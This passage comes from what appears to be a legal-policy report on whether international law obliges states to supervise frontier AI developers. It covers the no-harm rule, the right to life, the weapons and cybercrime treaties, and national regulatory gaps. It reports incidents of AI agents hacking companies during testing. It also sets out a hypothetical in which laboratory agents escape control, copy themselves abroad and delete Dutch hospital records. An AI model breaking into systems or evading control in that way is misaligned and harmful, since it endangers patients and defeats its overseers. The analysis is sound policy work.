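Customary international law imposes a separate duty, the no-harm rule. It goes back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes injury by fumes in another. The harm had to be serious, and the evidence of it had to be "clear and convincing". A private company owned the smelter, but Canada had to pay compensation and see that the company controlled its emissions. The precedent helps anyone who wants to hold a state responsible for failing to control an AI developer. However, the fumes had already done visible damage, so the tribunal did not have to decide what a state owes its neighbours when experts dispute whether any danger exists.

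*Corfu Channel* concerned naval mines rather than pollution. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The Court said that no state may knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. It would not presume that Albania knew about the mines just because they lay in its waters, but it allowed Britain to prove knowledge by circumstantial evidence. The same rule could help a foreign government that has no access to an AI developer's laboratory show what the developer's home state knew.

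In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The International Court of Justice held that a state must "use all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities that cause significant damage to another state's environment, which includes adopting rules and enforcing them with some vigilance. It found that Uruguay had not breached its duties on pollution, but had breached its procedural duties by failing to properly inform Argentina beforehand. If the same duties apply to AI, a government could supervise a laboratory competently and still break the law by keeping a serious danger secret from its neighbours.

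The Court applied the no-harm rule to climate change, to which every country contributes. It rejected the argument, made by some states in the proceedings, that the rule covers only direct damage from one country to another. It also confirmed that the duty arises once there is a risk of significant harm, before any harm occurs. A state must consider the probability and severity of the harm together, and take more care when the risk is greater. The Court's advisory opinions do not bind states, but Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark advisory opinion on States' legal obligations* describes this one as an authoritative interpretation that carries significant weight.

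The emphasis on severity helps the case for regulating AI. The 2001 draft articles on hazardous activities by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, go further and expressly include activities with a low probability of disastrous harm. They would also require states to authorise such activities in advance. If that rule applied to frontier AI, states would have to license at least the most dangerous training and testing. Courts cite parts of the articles as evidence of customary law, but states have never adopted them as a treaty.

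### What due diligence demands

A state meets the no-harm rule by exercising due diligence. The climate opinion sets out several parts of this standard, which would apply to AI roughly as follows.

A state must act on risks that it knows about or should know about, and it must seek the scientific information needed to assess them. A government therefore could not escape the duty by declining to test models or never asking developers what happened in their laboratories. The standard becomes more demanding as the science improves.

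The Court also expects more of a state with a strong economy and effective institutions than of a poor one. The United States, Britain and China would find it hard to argue that they lack the means to supervise a few laboratories. A small country that hosts a foreign company's data centre might reasonably argue that it cannot evaluate the models running there, but it would still have to do what it could.

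The state must regulate private companies. According to the United Nations text of the opinion, this requires legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism, and enough vigilance to make them work. The state is responsible for its own failure to regulate, not for everything a company does, so a government cannot defend itself by pointing out that the laboratory is private. International law treats the conduct of any level of government as the conduct of the whole country, so the United States could cite California's SB 53 in its defence even while the federal government tries to override it.

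Due diligence also includes procedural duties to assess the risks of dangerous activities and sometimes to notify and consult the countries at risk. In judging what a careful state would do, the Court considers non-binding standards as well as treaties. The text that seven AI companies signed in Paris in November has no penalties, but a court might one day use it as evidence that a government could reasonably have required independent evaluation.

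### Whether cases about pollution apply to software

*Corfu Channel* is the best authority for extending the duty to AI, because the Court described the duty in general terms. AI agents that break into another country's hospitals or ministries resemble mines in that the state they operate from may be the only government that can give an early warning.

Governments disagree about whether the duty of due diligence applies to computer networks. The Netherlands treats it as binding there. Britain said in 2021 that state practice did not yet establish such a rule, and Israel has taken a similar view. Under one of the UN's voluntary cyber norms, states should not knowingly allow wrongful cyber operations from their territory. Sceptics argue that states would not have made this norm voluntary if they thought custom already required it. The inference is reasonable, but a voluntary norm can also repeat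 a binding rule that some governments dispute.

The International Law Commission confined its draft articles to activities that cause harm through their "physical consequences", so the type of damage may matter more than the technology. Deleted bank records may fall outside that phrase, but there is a stronger case for including deaths after an attack on a power grid. The limit is therefore a bigger obstacle for ordinary hacking cases than for catastrophic ones, which largely involve mass death.

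A more serious difference is that much of the feared harm from AI, unlike drifting smoke, depends on a criminal's choice. Suppose a terrorist in one country uses a model from another to design a pathogen. The attack did not take place in the developer's country; only the tool came from there. States have dealt with dangerous exports mainly through specific rules, such as Security Council Resolution 1540, and the no-harm rule does not clearly cover such exports. The rule fits much better when a laboratory loses control of its own system. Stolen weights are an intermediate case, because the government may have tolerated poor security at home but the thief does the damage elsewhere.

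### What the right to life adds

The second possible source of a duty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a 1966 treaty with more than 170 member states. Article 6 gives every human being a right to life, which the law must protect, and forbids states to kill people arbitrarily. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, reads the article as also requiring states to protect people from others, including companies.

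The Committee explained its reading of the right to life in General Comment 36 (2018). States must take reasonable measures against "reasonably foreseeable threats", and a state can be in breach even if nobody has died. The Committee also endorsed precaution, but in a passage about the environment and climate change. Druzin and colleagues extend that passage to AI by arguing that courts should interpret the right to life so that it is effective in practice. They reason that a right protecting people only at the last moment would be useless against an irreversible danger.

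European case law contains both a strict and a more generous standard. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher who was obsessed with a pupil killed the boy's father, and the family blamed the police. The European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person, and found no breach. A risk to all humanity at some unknown date would almost certainly fail that test.

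The Court requires more of states when an activity is dangerous. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip and killed 39 people in the slum beside it. Experts had warned the authorities two years earlier, and the Court found a breach. In a later case about mudslides, it said that states must regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. Applied to AI, those duties would go well beyond the disclosure that SB 53 requires.

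Druzin and colleagues cite such cases to show that a potential threat is enough, but the cases only partly support this. In *Öneryıldız* the explosion had already happened, and engineers understood how methane accumulates. Nobody can yet explain in comparable detail how an AI system would kill everyone. The reasoning applies more readily to hazards that specialists can describe and test for, such as a model that gives a novice usable instructions for making a pathogen.

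In *Daniel Billy v Australia* (2022), Torres Strait Islanders complained to the Human Rights Committee that rising seas could make their homes uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. As Druzin and colleagues observe, the Committee was willing to consider a threat that far ahead. But it did not find a breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect or relocate the islanders. A government might likewise argue that it still has time to address the risks of AI. The reply would be that a state can build seawalls as the sea rises but may have no time to respond once an AI system has escaped human control.

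It is also unclear when the right protects people abroad. General Comment 36 covers companies whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the lives of people abroad. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar view of cross-border environmental damage in 2017. Druzin and colleagues conclude that the principle "clearly" extends to AI, but "clearly" is too strong given the positions of two other courts. The European Court took the opposite view in *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), refusing to let young people in Portugal complain about the greenhouse-gas emissions of 32 other states. The ICJ accepts that the ICCPR can apply outside a state's territory, but its climate opinion declined to say when.

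### Whether the United States is already in breach

Some lawyers and campaigners could use these rules to argue that the United States, which joined the ICCPR in 1992, is violating it now. In 2023 a White House plan for AI research acknowledged "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", so the government cannot claim to be unaware of the risk. It still has no licensing or supervision of the kind that the European Court expects for dangerous activities. Under General Comment 36, that omission can be a breach even if nobody has died.

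The American government could answer, among other things, that it knew of a possible long-term risk but that this does not make extinction "reasonably foreseeable". A sentence in a research plan can show that the government knew of a hypothesis without showing that it thought the hypothesis likely. This defence is weaker for incidents like those of 2026, which the companies have reported.

The United States could also argue that it has already acted. California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes on frontier AI, negligence law applies throughout the country, and the Commerce Department has shown that it can force a company to withdraw a model. A critic would have to show that these measures are inadequate, which is harder than showing that they do not exist. The critic's best evidence would be that none of the state statutes limits how much risk a developer may create.

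The United States also rejects the Committee's view of the ICCPR's reach. Article 2 protects people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the United States reads this as requiring both. If that is right, it owes no duty under the treaty to a hospital patient in Rotterdam. But this matters little to the argument about extinction, because a disaster that killed everyone would kill people in Chicago, whom the United States has a duty to protect on either reading.

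General comments do not bind states, and the United States objected to a draft of this one, including what it said about private companies. The ICJ has said it gives the Committee's interpretations great weight, so the US objection does not settle the matter. Still, the argument that a state is in breach is respectable but not established, because it applies a contested reading of a general text to a disputed danger.

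An individual cannot put the argument to the Committee, because the United States has not joined the protocol that allows private complaints. American courts will not ordinarily hear it either, since the Senate approved the treaty on the understanding that its main provisions would not be directly enforceable there. Another state could complain to the Committee under Article 41 if it, like the United States, had accepted that procedure, but no state is known to have used it. If the two states did not reach a settlement, the Committee could report only the facts and their arguments, without ruling on who was right.

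National courts elsewhere can be more useful. In 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court relied on the European Convention on Human Rights in *Urgenda* to order the government to cut emissions faster. A Dutch group could try the same approach with AI, but an order to the Dutch government would have little effect on training in California.

### A laboratory in London loses control of its agents

Suppose a laboratory in London loses control of several hundred AI agents during a test on a Monday. The agents break into hospital networks in the Netherlands and start deleting records. The laboratory informs the British government on Tuesday morning.

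If due diligence applies to networks, Britain must now use the means it has. It should make the laboratory shut down the servers it controls and ask British cloud companies to cut the agents off. It should also warn the Dutch government and pass on any technical details that would help the hospitals block the attack. Before tests resume, it should find out what went wrong and require better containment. Britain does not have to succeed, so if some agents have copied themselves to servers in a third country, it must help to trace them but does not break the law merely because they keep running.

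British statute may not let ministers order the shutdown, but a state cannot use gaps in its own law as a defence to an international claim. The lack of an adequate power could itself be the breach, because due diligence requires a state to have a working national system before the emergency.

The Dutch government would probably complain that Britain reacted too slowly once it knew, which resembles *Corfu Channel*. It would probably also complain that Britain should have regulated such tests in the first place. Britain could hardly call an escape unforeseeable after the break-in at Hugging Face. It could reply that its health-and-safety statute and negligence law already required care, and the court would have to decide whether those laws were enough.

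The Netherlands could claim much more money under one complaint than the other. Suppose the attack costs the Netherlands €300 million, of which €40 million is lost before the British government knows anything. If Britain does not warn the Dutch until Friday, and a prompt warning would have prevented half of the remaining €260 million, the delay caused €130 million of the loss. If the Netherlands can show that proper regulation would have prevented the escape, it can claim the full €300 million. Either way, it must prove what the United Nations text calls a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between Britain's failure and the damage. It would not need that proof to establish a breach or to demand that Britain stop a continuing one.

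The Netherlands is the obvious claimant. Only states can be parties to ICJ cases, so the hospitals would have to persuade the Dutch government to act or sue the laboratory themselves. Other countries could complain only if Britain owed the duty to all states. The ICJ recognised such a duty for the climate because every country has an interest in the atmosphere, but hospital records in one country are not a shared resource. An AI system that threatened everyone would give other states a better case, though they could claim compensation only on behalf of the victims.

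The case could go to the ICJ because both governments have accepted its general jurisdiction, subject to reservations. It would also make a good test, since the two disagree about whether due diligence binds states in cyberspace. If the laboratory were in San Francisco, the Netherlands would have much more trouble bringing the case. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so the Netherlands would need either US consent or a treaty giving the Court jurisdiction over the dispute. China has not accepted the Court's general jurisdiction either, so the two countries that matter most for frontier AI are among the hardest to sue there.

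A country that wins a judgment might not be paid. In 1949 the ICJ ordered Albania to compensate Britain, but the two governments did not settle the debt until the 1990s. The Security Council can enforce the Court's judgments, but Britain, China and the United States can each veto a resolution to enforce them. The Netherlands could respond on its own by suspending some of its obligations to Britain, as long as the response was proportionate and did not involve force. Against a much more powerful country, that remedy may do the victim more harm than good.

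*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds the rules on responsibility and compensation for cross-border AI harm underdeveloped. The Dutch case suggests that the deeper problem is the lack of a court. Existing rules already distinguish a company's conduct from a state's and provide a method for measuring the loss, but they cannot make an unwilling government appear before a judge.

### How precise the duty is

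A duty may exist but be too vague to guide anyone. The ICJ could describe a strict standard for climate change partly because states had already agreed on a target of limiting warming to 1.5°C and had set up a scientific panel whose findings they broadly accepted. Judges could measure a government's effort against these. No treaty sets an acceptable probability of catastrophe from AI or specifies how well a laboratory must contain its agents. The UN's panel on AI could eventually play the same scientific role, but it is new.

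Without such a standard, a court could condemn only the clearest failures. If the court accepted that the duty applied to software, a government that knew of a dangerous escape and did nothing would lose under almost any version of the duty. A government that required testing and incident reports but set no limit on risk would have a fair chance of winning, because international law leaves states considerable choice over how to protect people. General international law probably does not require, say, a licence for every large training run.

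The climate opinion also holds that states have a duty to co-operate. They must make good-faith efforts to find suitable forms of collective action, though they need not conclude treaties. If the same duty applied to AI, a government could refuse a particular treaty without breaking the law, but it would be in a weaker position if it refused all serious discussion of a danger that no country could control alone. The Court tied this duty to the environment and to the UN Charter's general aim of co-operation, so extending it to AI is plausible but untested.

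### The six questions

| Law | Whom it binds | When it applies | What it demands | Hazards | Who enforces it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-harm rule | States | Once a state knows, or should know, of a serious risk | Due diligence, including regulation of companies, risk assessment and warnings | Significant cross-border harm; application to software disputed | Injured states, before the ICJ only with consent | All states |
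| Right to life under the ICCPR | States that joined | Once a threat to life is reasonably foreseeable | Reasonable protective measures, including against companies | Threats to life; extinction risk untested | Human Rights Committee, without binding power, and some national courts | People under the state's jurisdiction; wider reach disputed |
| Duty to co-operate | States | Continuously | Good-faith efforts at collective action | Established for the environment; AI untested | As for the no-harm rule | All states |

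States could clarify these duties without suing anyone. The UN General Assembly can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion by majority vote, and no country can veto the request. The Assembly asked for the climate opinion in March 2023 and received it about 28 months later. A similar request on AI could settle whether due diligence applies to software and what it requires of states that host frontier developers. The United States and China could ignore the answer, but their own lawyers, other governments and national courts would find it harder to say the law was unclear.

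## Checking the treaties that already exist

Treaties state some duties more precisely than custom does, and several already cover ways AI could cause mass death, such as biological weapons, chemical weapons and attacks on computers. States wrote most of them before large language models existed, so how they apply to an AI developer depends on general words such as "assist", "prevent" and "intentionally".

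### The two weapons conventions

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has the most useful wording. Article I forbids member states from helping anyone, in any way, to do what the convention prohibits, such as making a chemical weapon. Article VII requires each member to apply the same prohibitions to people and companies in its territory and to enforce them through criminal law. The United States must therefore prohibit AI companies from helping anyone make a chemical weapon.

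Suppose a man in France wants to make a nerve agent and gets the steps he is missing from a model that a Californian company sells online. The model has helped him in the ordinary sense, but the Chemical Weapons Convention does not specify what state of mind assisting requires, and the American statute implementing it punishes only those who assist "knowingly". The company commits no offence if it has no idea what he is doing. Its staff might commit one if they read his conversations, understood them and let him continue.

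The United States can plausibly argue that this statute is all Article VII requires. Article VI of the convention also requires a state to ensure that toxic chemicals are made and used only for permitted purposes. That duty covers chemicals in places the state controls, and in this case the chemicals are in France. France therefore has the clearest duty to prevent the weapon, although the United States is best placed to make the developer fix its model.

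The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention divides responsibility similarly. Article IV obliges a member to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the making of biological weapons in its territory or anywhere under its control. If an American terrorist could make a pathogen only with a model's help, a requirement to test and filter models might be a necessary measure. A government could answer that it already restricts access to dangerous pathogens and that the treaty leaves the choice of measures to each state.

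The biological convention's ban on assistance is narrower than many people assume. The treaty text, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, forbids assisting "any State, group of States or international organizations", which does not include a lone terrorist. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, describes the ban more broadly, as covering help to "anyone" in acquiring biological weapons. This wider reading has some support, because members have agreed at review conferences that the article covers recipients below the level of the state. But that agreement fits the article's ban on transferring weapons and materials better than its ban on assistance, and AI models usually supply only information.

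The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention define a weapon largely by its purpose, since the same chemical or microbe may have a peaceful use. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported that they had changed a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it proposed about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers wanted to show the danger and made none of the molecules, so they had not developed a weapon. Neither convention has a rule on publishing such a model.

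### Inspections for chemicals but not for biology

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments declare the plants that make or use certain chemicals above set quantities, and the inspectors visit those plants to check the declarations. A member state can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any location in another member's territory. The organisation's executive council can stop such an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

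No member is known to have used this power. In theory, a government could ask the inspectors to visit an American data centre if it suspected the United States of letting a company there help make chemical weapons. But the inspectors could learn nothing about a model's abilities from chemical samples, and would need different skills and tests.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and for years the government blamed contaminated meat. States began negotiating an inspection protocol in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any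 permanent member can veto a response.

For inspectors, AI resembles biology more than chemistry. Making chemical weapons on a military scale takes large quantities of particular ingredients, which inspectors can measure, while a small sample of a microbe can grow into a large stock. Similarly, a thief can copy model weights and leave nothing missing for an inspector to find. AI companies would probably also object that inspections could expose commercial secrets.

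### Security Council Resolution 1540

In 2004 the Security Council's Resolution 1540 ordered every UN member to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private actors. The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* explains that the resolution is binding because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. States therefore did not have to ratify it.

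*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which normally includes an AI company as well as a terrorist. It requires states to adopt and enforce effective laws that forbid non-state actors to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or to assist in making them. The resolution therefore covers help to a lone terrorist, which the Biological Weapons Convention may not. But like the convention, it does not define assistance, so a state can probably comply by punishing only deliberate help.

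The resolution's third paragraph could affect developers more, because it obliges states to control "related materials", which include technology that someone could use to design or produce these weapons. States must account for such items, secure them, protect them physically and control their export. If dangerous model weights counted as related materials, these duties would cover a developer that stored them carelessly.

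A technology counts only if it appears in a relevant treaty or multilateral arrangement, or on a national control list. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement of exporting countries, restricts some technical know-how for making listed pathogens and chemicals. Detailed unpublished instructions that a model produces might therefore qualify, but the group has not listed the models. A government could list models on its own. According to the WTO, neither the resolution nor the committee that oversees it requires any particular list, so each government largely decides whether it has a duty to secure model weights. The January 2025 American control on model weights might have created such a duty, but the government abandoned it.

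Many governments have still not carried out the resolution's duties, and the committee can offer help but cannot impose fines. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026) records that 157 states had named a contact point by March 2026, but only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had export-control legislation. The committee had recently published its first technical guide to export controls, which is voluntary, and its group of experts had vacancies. In 2025 the committee's chair told the Council that full implementation "remains a long-term task", according to the United Nations' *9973rd Meeting (AM)*.

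### What the cybercrime conventions criminalise

The Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the EU, produced the first cybercrime treaty, the Budapest Convention, in 2001. About 80 countries belong to the convention, including the United States but not China or Russia. Members must make it a crime to enter a computer without permission, damage data or seriously disrupt a system. These offences apply only when someone acts "intentionally", so the convention would not have obliged the United States to punish the break-in at Hugging Face if nobody at OpenAI intended it.

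The convention also covers hacking tools, but only those designed or adapted primarily for crime, and only if the supplier intends a criminal use. A general-purpose model does not fit that description. The same article protects authorised security testing, but this would not cover an attack on a company that had not agreed to take part.

Under Article 12, on corporate liability, states must be able to hold a company liable when poor supervision by its managers has made possible an offence that "a natural person acting under its authority" committed for the company's benefit. The penalty may be criminal, civil or administrative, so even a country that does not prosecute companies must provide one. Article 12 applies if an employee uses an AI agent to steal a rival's data because his manager failed to supervise him. It does not apply if the agent breaks in by itself, however bad the supervision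 was, because no natural person has committed the underlying offence.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, follows much of this design. The chair of the negotiations said it aimed to prohibit certain conduct by individuals, according to CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime*. Article 18 requires states to make companies liable for taking part in the offences, but gives states considerable freedom in how they do so. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* records that Vietnam will apply criminal liability to companies only as far as its own code already allows. Azerbaijan will treat illegal access as a crime only if the intruder gets past security measures to obtain data, or has other dishonest or criminal intent.

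The UN convention is also not in force, because it needs 40 ratifications. By early November 2026, 95 states had signed it and three had ratified it, according to Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026). At three a year, the remaining 37 would take more than 12 years, although ratifications often speed up once governments have passed the necessary laws. The United States has not signed and says it is still reviewing the text, according to FIRE's *Countries are hiding censorship in ‘cybercrime’ bills*.

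### Talks on a cybercrime protocol

Governments have nevertheless begun to discuss a protocol that would add offences to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes the proposals. Russia's draft would add the criminal use of AI, extremism and offences about historical content. China would criminalise the deliberate spread of false information with AI, and would allow firms that supply advertising, technical support or payment services to be held liable if they "should have known" that criminals were using their services.

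China's "should have known" standard is close to negligence, and states could adapt it to developers that ignore obvious misuse. But the standard applies only when the customer is a criminal. None of the proposals that Anjum and Abdalla describe would make it an offence to carelessly lose control of an AI agent.

The EU, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint. Britain wants states to ask first whether the convention is insufficient and then whether other international agreements leave a gap. Anjum and Abdalla take a similar view, noting that the convention's offences apply whatever technology a criminal uses. They are right about a criminal who uses AI to hack a bank, since the criminal supplies the intent. A break-in that no human directed seems to meet Britain's test, because neither cybercrime convention covers it.

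The United States has questioned whether to hold talks before the convention is in force, according to CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements*. Democracies also have reasons to distrust the process. FIRE warns that the convention will help authoritarian governments obtain data about their critics, and the Russian proposals would add electronic surveillance and undercover operations online. A useful clause on AI agents could fail because states reject the rest of the package.

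### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty devoted to AI. It is the only treaty here that explicitly requires states to manage AI risks. Article 16 obliges members to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must account for the severity and probability of harm, continue throughout a system's life and, where appropriate, require testing before first use. Members must also consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban.

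A catastrophe that killed thousands of people would violate their right to life, so Article 16 of the Council of Europe's AI convention can cover catastrophic risk even though it does not use the term. But the article lets each government decide how much risk is acceptable. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the negotiating documents and found that states had lowered protection during drafting.

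Private companies were among the most contested subjects. The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For other companies, each member must "address" the risks and declare whether it will apply the convention's main obligations or take other appropriate measures. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway will apply the obligations to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply them through its AI Act to companies that place AI systems on the European market, make them available or use them there. The convention therefore adds little to the existing duties of a developer that sells in Europe.

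The convention also has two exclusions that matter for frontier AI. First, members do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence at all. A company that trained a hacking model for an intelligence agency could therefore fall outside the convention. Second, it does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would probably cover a test that might let agents into hospital networks, but probably not a training run that produced a dangerous ability without any test that affected anyone.

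By late October 2026, the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. China has not signed.

### Whether states could extend these treaties

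Defenders of existing law can make a good case from the biological and chemical weapons conventions. Nearly every country, including the United States and China, belongs to both, and Resolution 1540 binds all UN members. These instruments ban the most lethal things a person could do with a model's help, and their broad wording has let states apply them to new science. Members of the biological convention, for example, have agreed that it covers artificially created microbes as well as natural ones.

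They could similarly agree that "necessary measures" under Article IV include making developers test whether their models help people build biological weapons. Under the law of treaties, courts and governments must take such an agreement into account when they interpret the text, and nobody has to ratify it. The next review conference is due by 2027, but these conferences work by consensus, so one government can block a decision. In 2022, members could not agree on their usual article-by-article declaration. An agreed interpretation would also leave each government to write its own testing rules.

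The Security Council could act faster. It plans a comprehensive review of Resolution 1540 in 2027, and could adopt a new resolution that lists dangerous model weights as "related materials". The new resolution would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto, and would oblige every UN member to secure those weights. The United States and China could each veto it, but they could also stay out of a new treaty. Some governments complained in 2004 that fifteen states should not legislate for everyone, and they would probably object again. The UAE Mission to the UN has warned in the Council that non-state actors could use AI to acquire weapons of mass destruction.

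Existing treaties are harder to apply when no human intends the harm. Suppose an AI agent that runs an automated laboratory in Boston makes a lethal virus while pursuing a badly specified research goal. The Biological Weapons Convention might still apply, because it bans microbes of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, regardless of intent. If it does, the United States would have a duty to prevent the accident, although its criminal statute, which covers those who act "knowingly", might not apply to anyone at the company. The government could argue that the company was doing peaceful research and that the convention concerns weapons, not laboratory accidents.

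If the escaped agent attacked a power grid instead, neither weapons convention would apply. A court could not fairly read "intentionally" in a cybercrime treaty to include an event no person intended, especially since people could go to prison for it. States would have to add a new duty by protocol. The smallest useful change would be to extend the rule on poor supervision to intrusions by a company's AI systems. States could then fine the company without having to find a guilty employee. But a protocol would be as hard to ratify as a new treaty on AI.

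Risks from training are even harder to fit into these treaties. A company that trains a model able to design a pathogen has neither made a pathogen nor helped a terrorist. A new resolution on weights could require the company to protect the finished model from theft, but it would not limit which abilities the company may give a model or require it to stop a dangerous training run. States could put such limits in a protocol to the biological convention. They would probably need a separate agreement for AI systems that might escape human control, since that risk has little to do with biology.

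### The six questions

| Law | Whom it binds | When it applies | What it demands | Hazards | Who enforces it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | States; companies through national law | Continuously | Ban the weapons and help in making them; accept inspections | Chemical weapons | Inspectors and national prosecutors | Nearly all states |
| Biological Weapons Convention | States; companies through national law | Continuously | Prohibit and prevent the weapons | Biological weapons | National authorities; complaints to the Security Council | Nearly all states |
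| Resolution 1540 | States; companies through national law | Continuously | Ban private actors from making the weapons or helping; control related materials | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | National authorities; a committee without penalties | All UN members |
| Budapest Convention | States; people and companies through national law | Once someone commits or attempts an offence | Punish intentional cybercrime, including by companies | Attacks on computers | National prosecutors | About 80 states |
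| UN Convention against Cybercrime | No state yet | Not in force | Similar to the Budapest Convention | Cybercrime | National prosecutors | Three ratifications |
| Council of Europe AI convention | No state yet | Not in force; largely excludes research before release | Assess and reduce risks from AI | Risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | National oversight bodies; reports to other members | One ratification, by the EU |

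Outside the field of weapons, none of these instruments binds both the United States and China, although China has signed the UN cybercrime convention.

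## Deciding which gaps national law can close

No existing treaty clearly requires the United States and China to supervise their AI laboratories, but either government could introduce such supervision by passing a statute. States need a new treaty only for gaps that a country cannot or will not close on its own. Five gaps may qualify: companies' internal use of models, the lack of a general power to stop dangerous training, weak sanctions, openly released weights, and competition between countries.

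### The least demanding remedy for each gap

Internal deployment went wrong at Google as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* notes that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during testing in May. In the EU, whether the law covers internal models is partly a question of interpretation. Huijts, a competition lawyer, favours the narrow reading of the AI Act, under which the Act generally doesn't cover them. The Commission could issue guidance that adopts the broad reading for models a company later sells, and a court could confirm it. To cover models that a company never sells, the EU would probably have to amend the Act.

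California would also have to amend its law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 sets no criteria for developers' summaries of internal-use risk and does not require them to hand over the underlying assessments. The state could publish a template, but probably could not force companies to use it. The company-wide statute that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose could also cover how a developer protects secret algorithms and whether it watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems. These rules would apply even if the company never released a model.

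No American agency has a clear general power to stop a dangerous training run, and only Congress or a state legislature can create that power. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) describe one version, approval regulation, which requires a developer to show that a model is safe before training or releasing it. American regulators already approve aircraft designs, new drugs and nuclear reactors this way. A country can close this gap for its own laboratories unless fear of foreign rivals stops it from legislating.

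Weak sanctions are the easiest gap to close. California could raise the $1 million maximum penalty in SB 53 on its own. Congress could attach penalties to the promises in the White House Accord. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the Accord provides for no public authority to receive reports or punish breaches.

Openly released weights are much harder for one country to control. It can forbid its own developers to publish dangerous models, but criminals can still download equally capable ones from foreign laboratories. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects that without intervention, today's frontier risks will eventually come from open models on consumer hardware. The least demanding remedy is matching statutes in every country that hosts a capable developer. A government can also protect people after a model is released, for example by requiring sellers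 of synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences.

Governments leave the other gaps open partly because their countries compete. How to deal with this competition depends on what each government would do if it could rely on the others.

| Gap | Least demanding remedy | Is one country's law enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | EU guidance or a court ruling for models later sold; otherwise a statute | Yes, for its own laboratories |
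| No general power to stop training | A statute | Yes, for its own laboratories |
| Weak sanctions | An amendment to a statute | Yes |
| Openly released weights | Matching national statutes | No |
| Competition between countries | Matching statutes, or an enforceable agreement if each country would gain by cheating | No |

### When regulating alone pays

Two hypothetical countries, A and B, both host frontier developers. If unregulated, each country's developers cause $10 billion a year in expected harm, some of it at home and the rest in the other country. A safety law prevents all the harm from a country's own developers and costs that country $4 billion a year. A country that regulates alone also loses $3 billion of business, $1 billion of which goes to the other country. The tables show each country's yearly gain in billions of dollars compared with neither regulating, with A's gain first.

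Suppose that 80 per cent of the harm falls on the country whose developers cause it.

| | B regulates | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A regulates** | 6, 6 | 1, 3 |
| **A does not** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If A regulates alone, it avoids $8 billion of harm at home, spends $4 billion and loses $3 billion of business, so it gains $1 billion. If B regulates too, A gains $6 billion by regulating and $3 billion by not regulating. A should therefore regulate whatever B does, so national law is enough.

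If 60 per cent of the harm falls at home, A's best choice depends on B.

| | B regulates | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A regulates** | 6, 6 | −1, 5 |
| **A does not** | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Country A now loses $1 billion by regulating alone, but still does better by regulating if Country B does. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Neither country wants to cheat, so each needs only assurance that the other will act. Matching statutes that take effect on the same day might provide that assurance.

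If only 20 per cent of the harm falls at home, each country would rather leave regulation to the other.

| | B regulates | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A regulates** | 6, 6 | −5, 9 |
| **A does not** | 9, −5 | 0, 0 |

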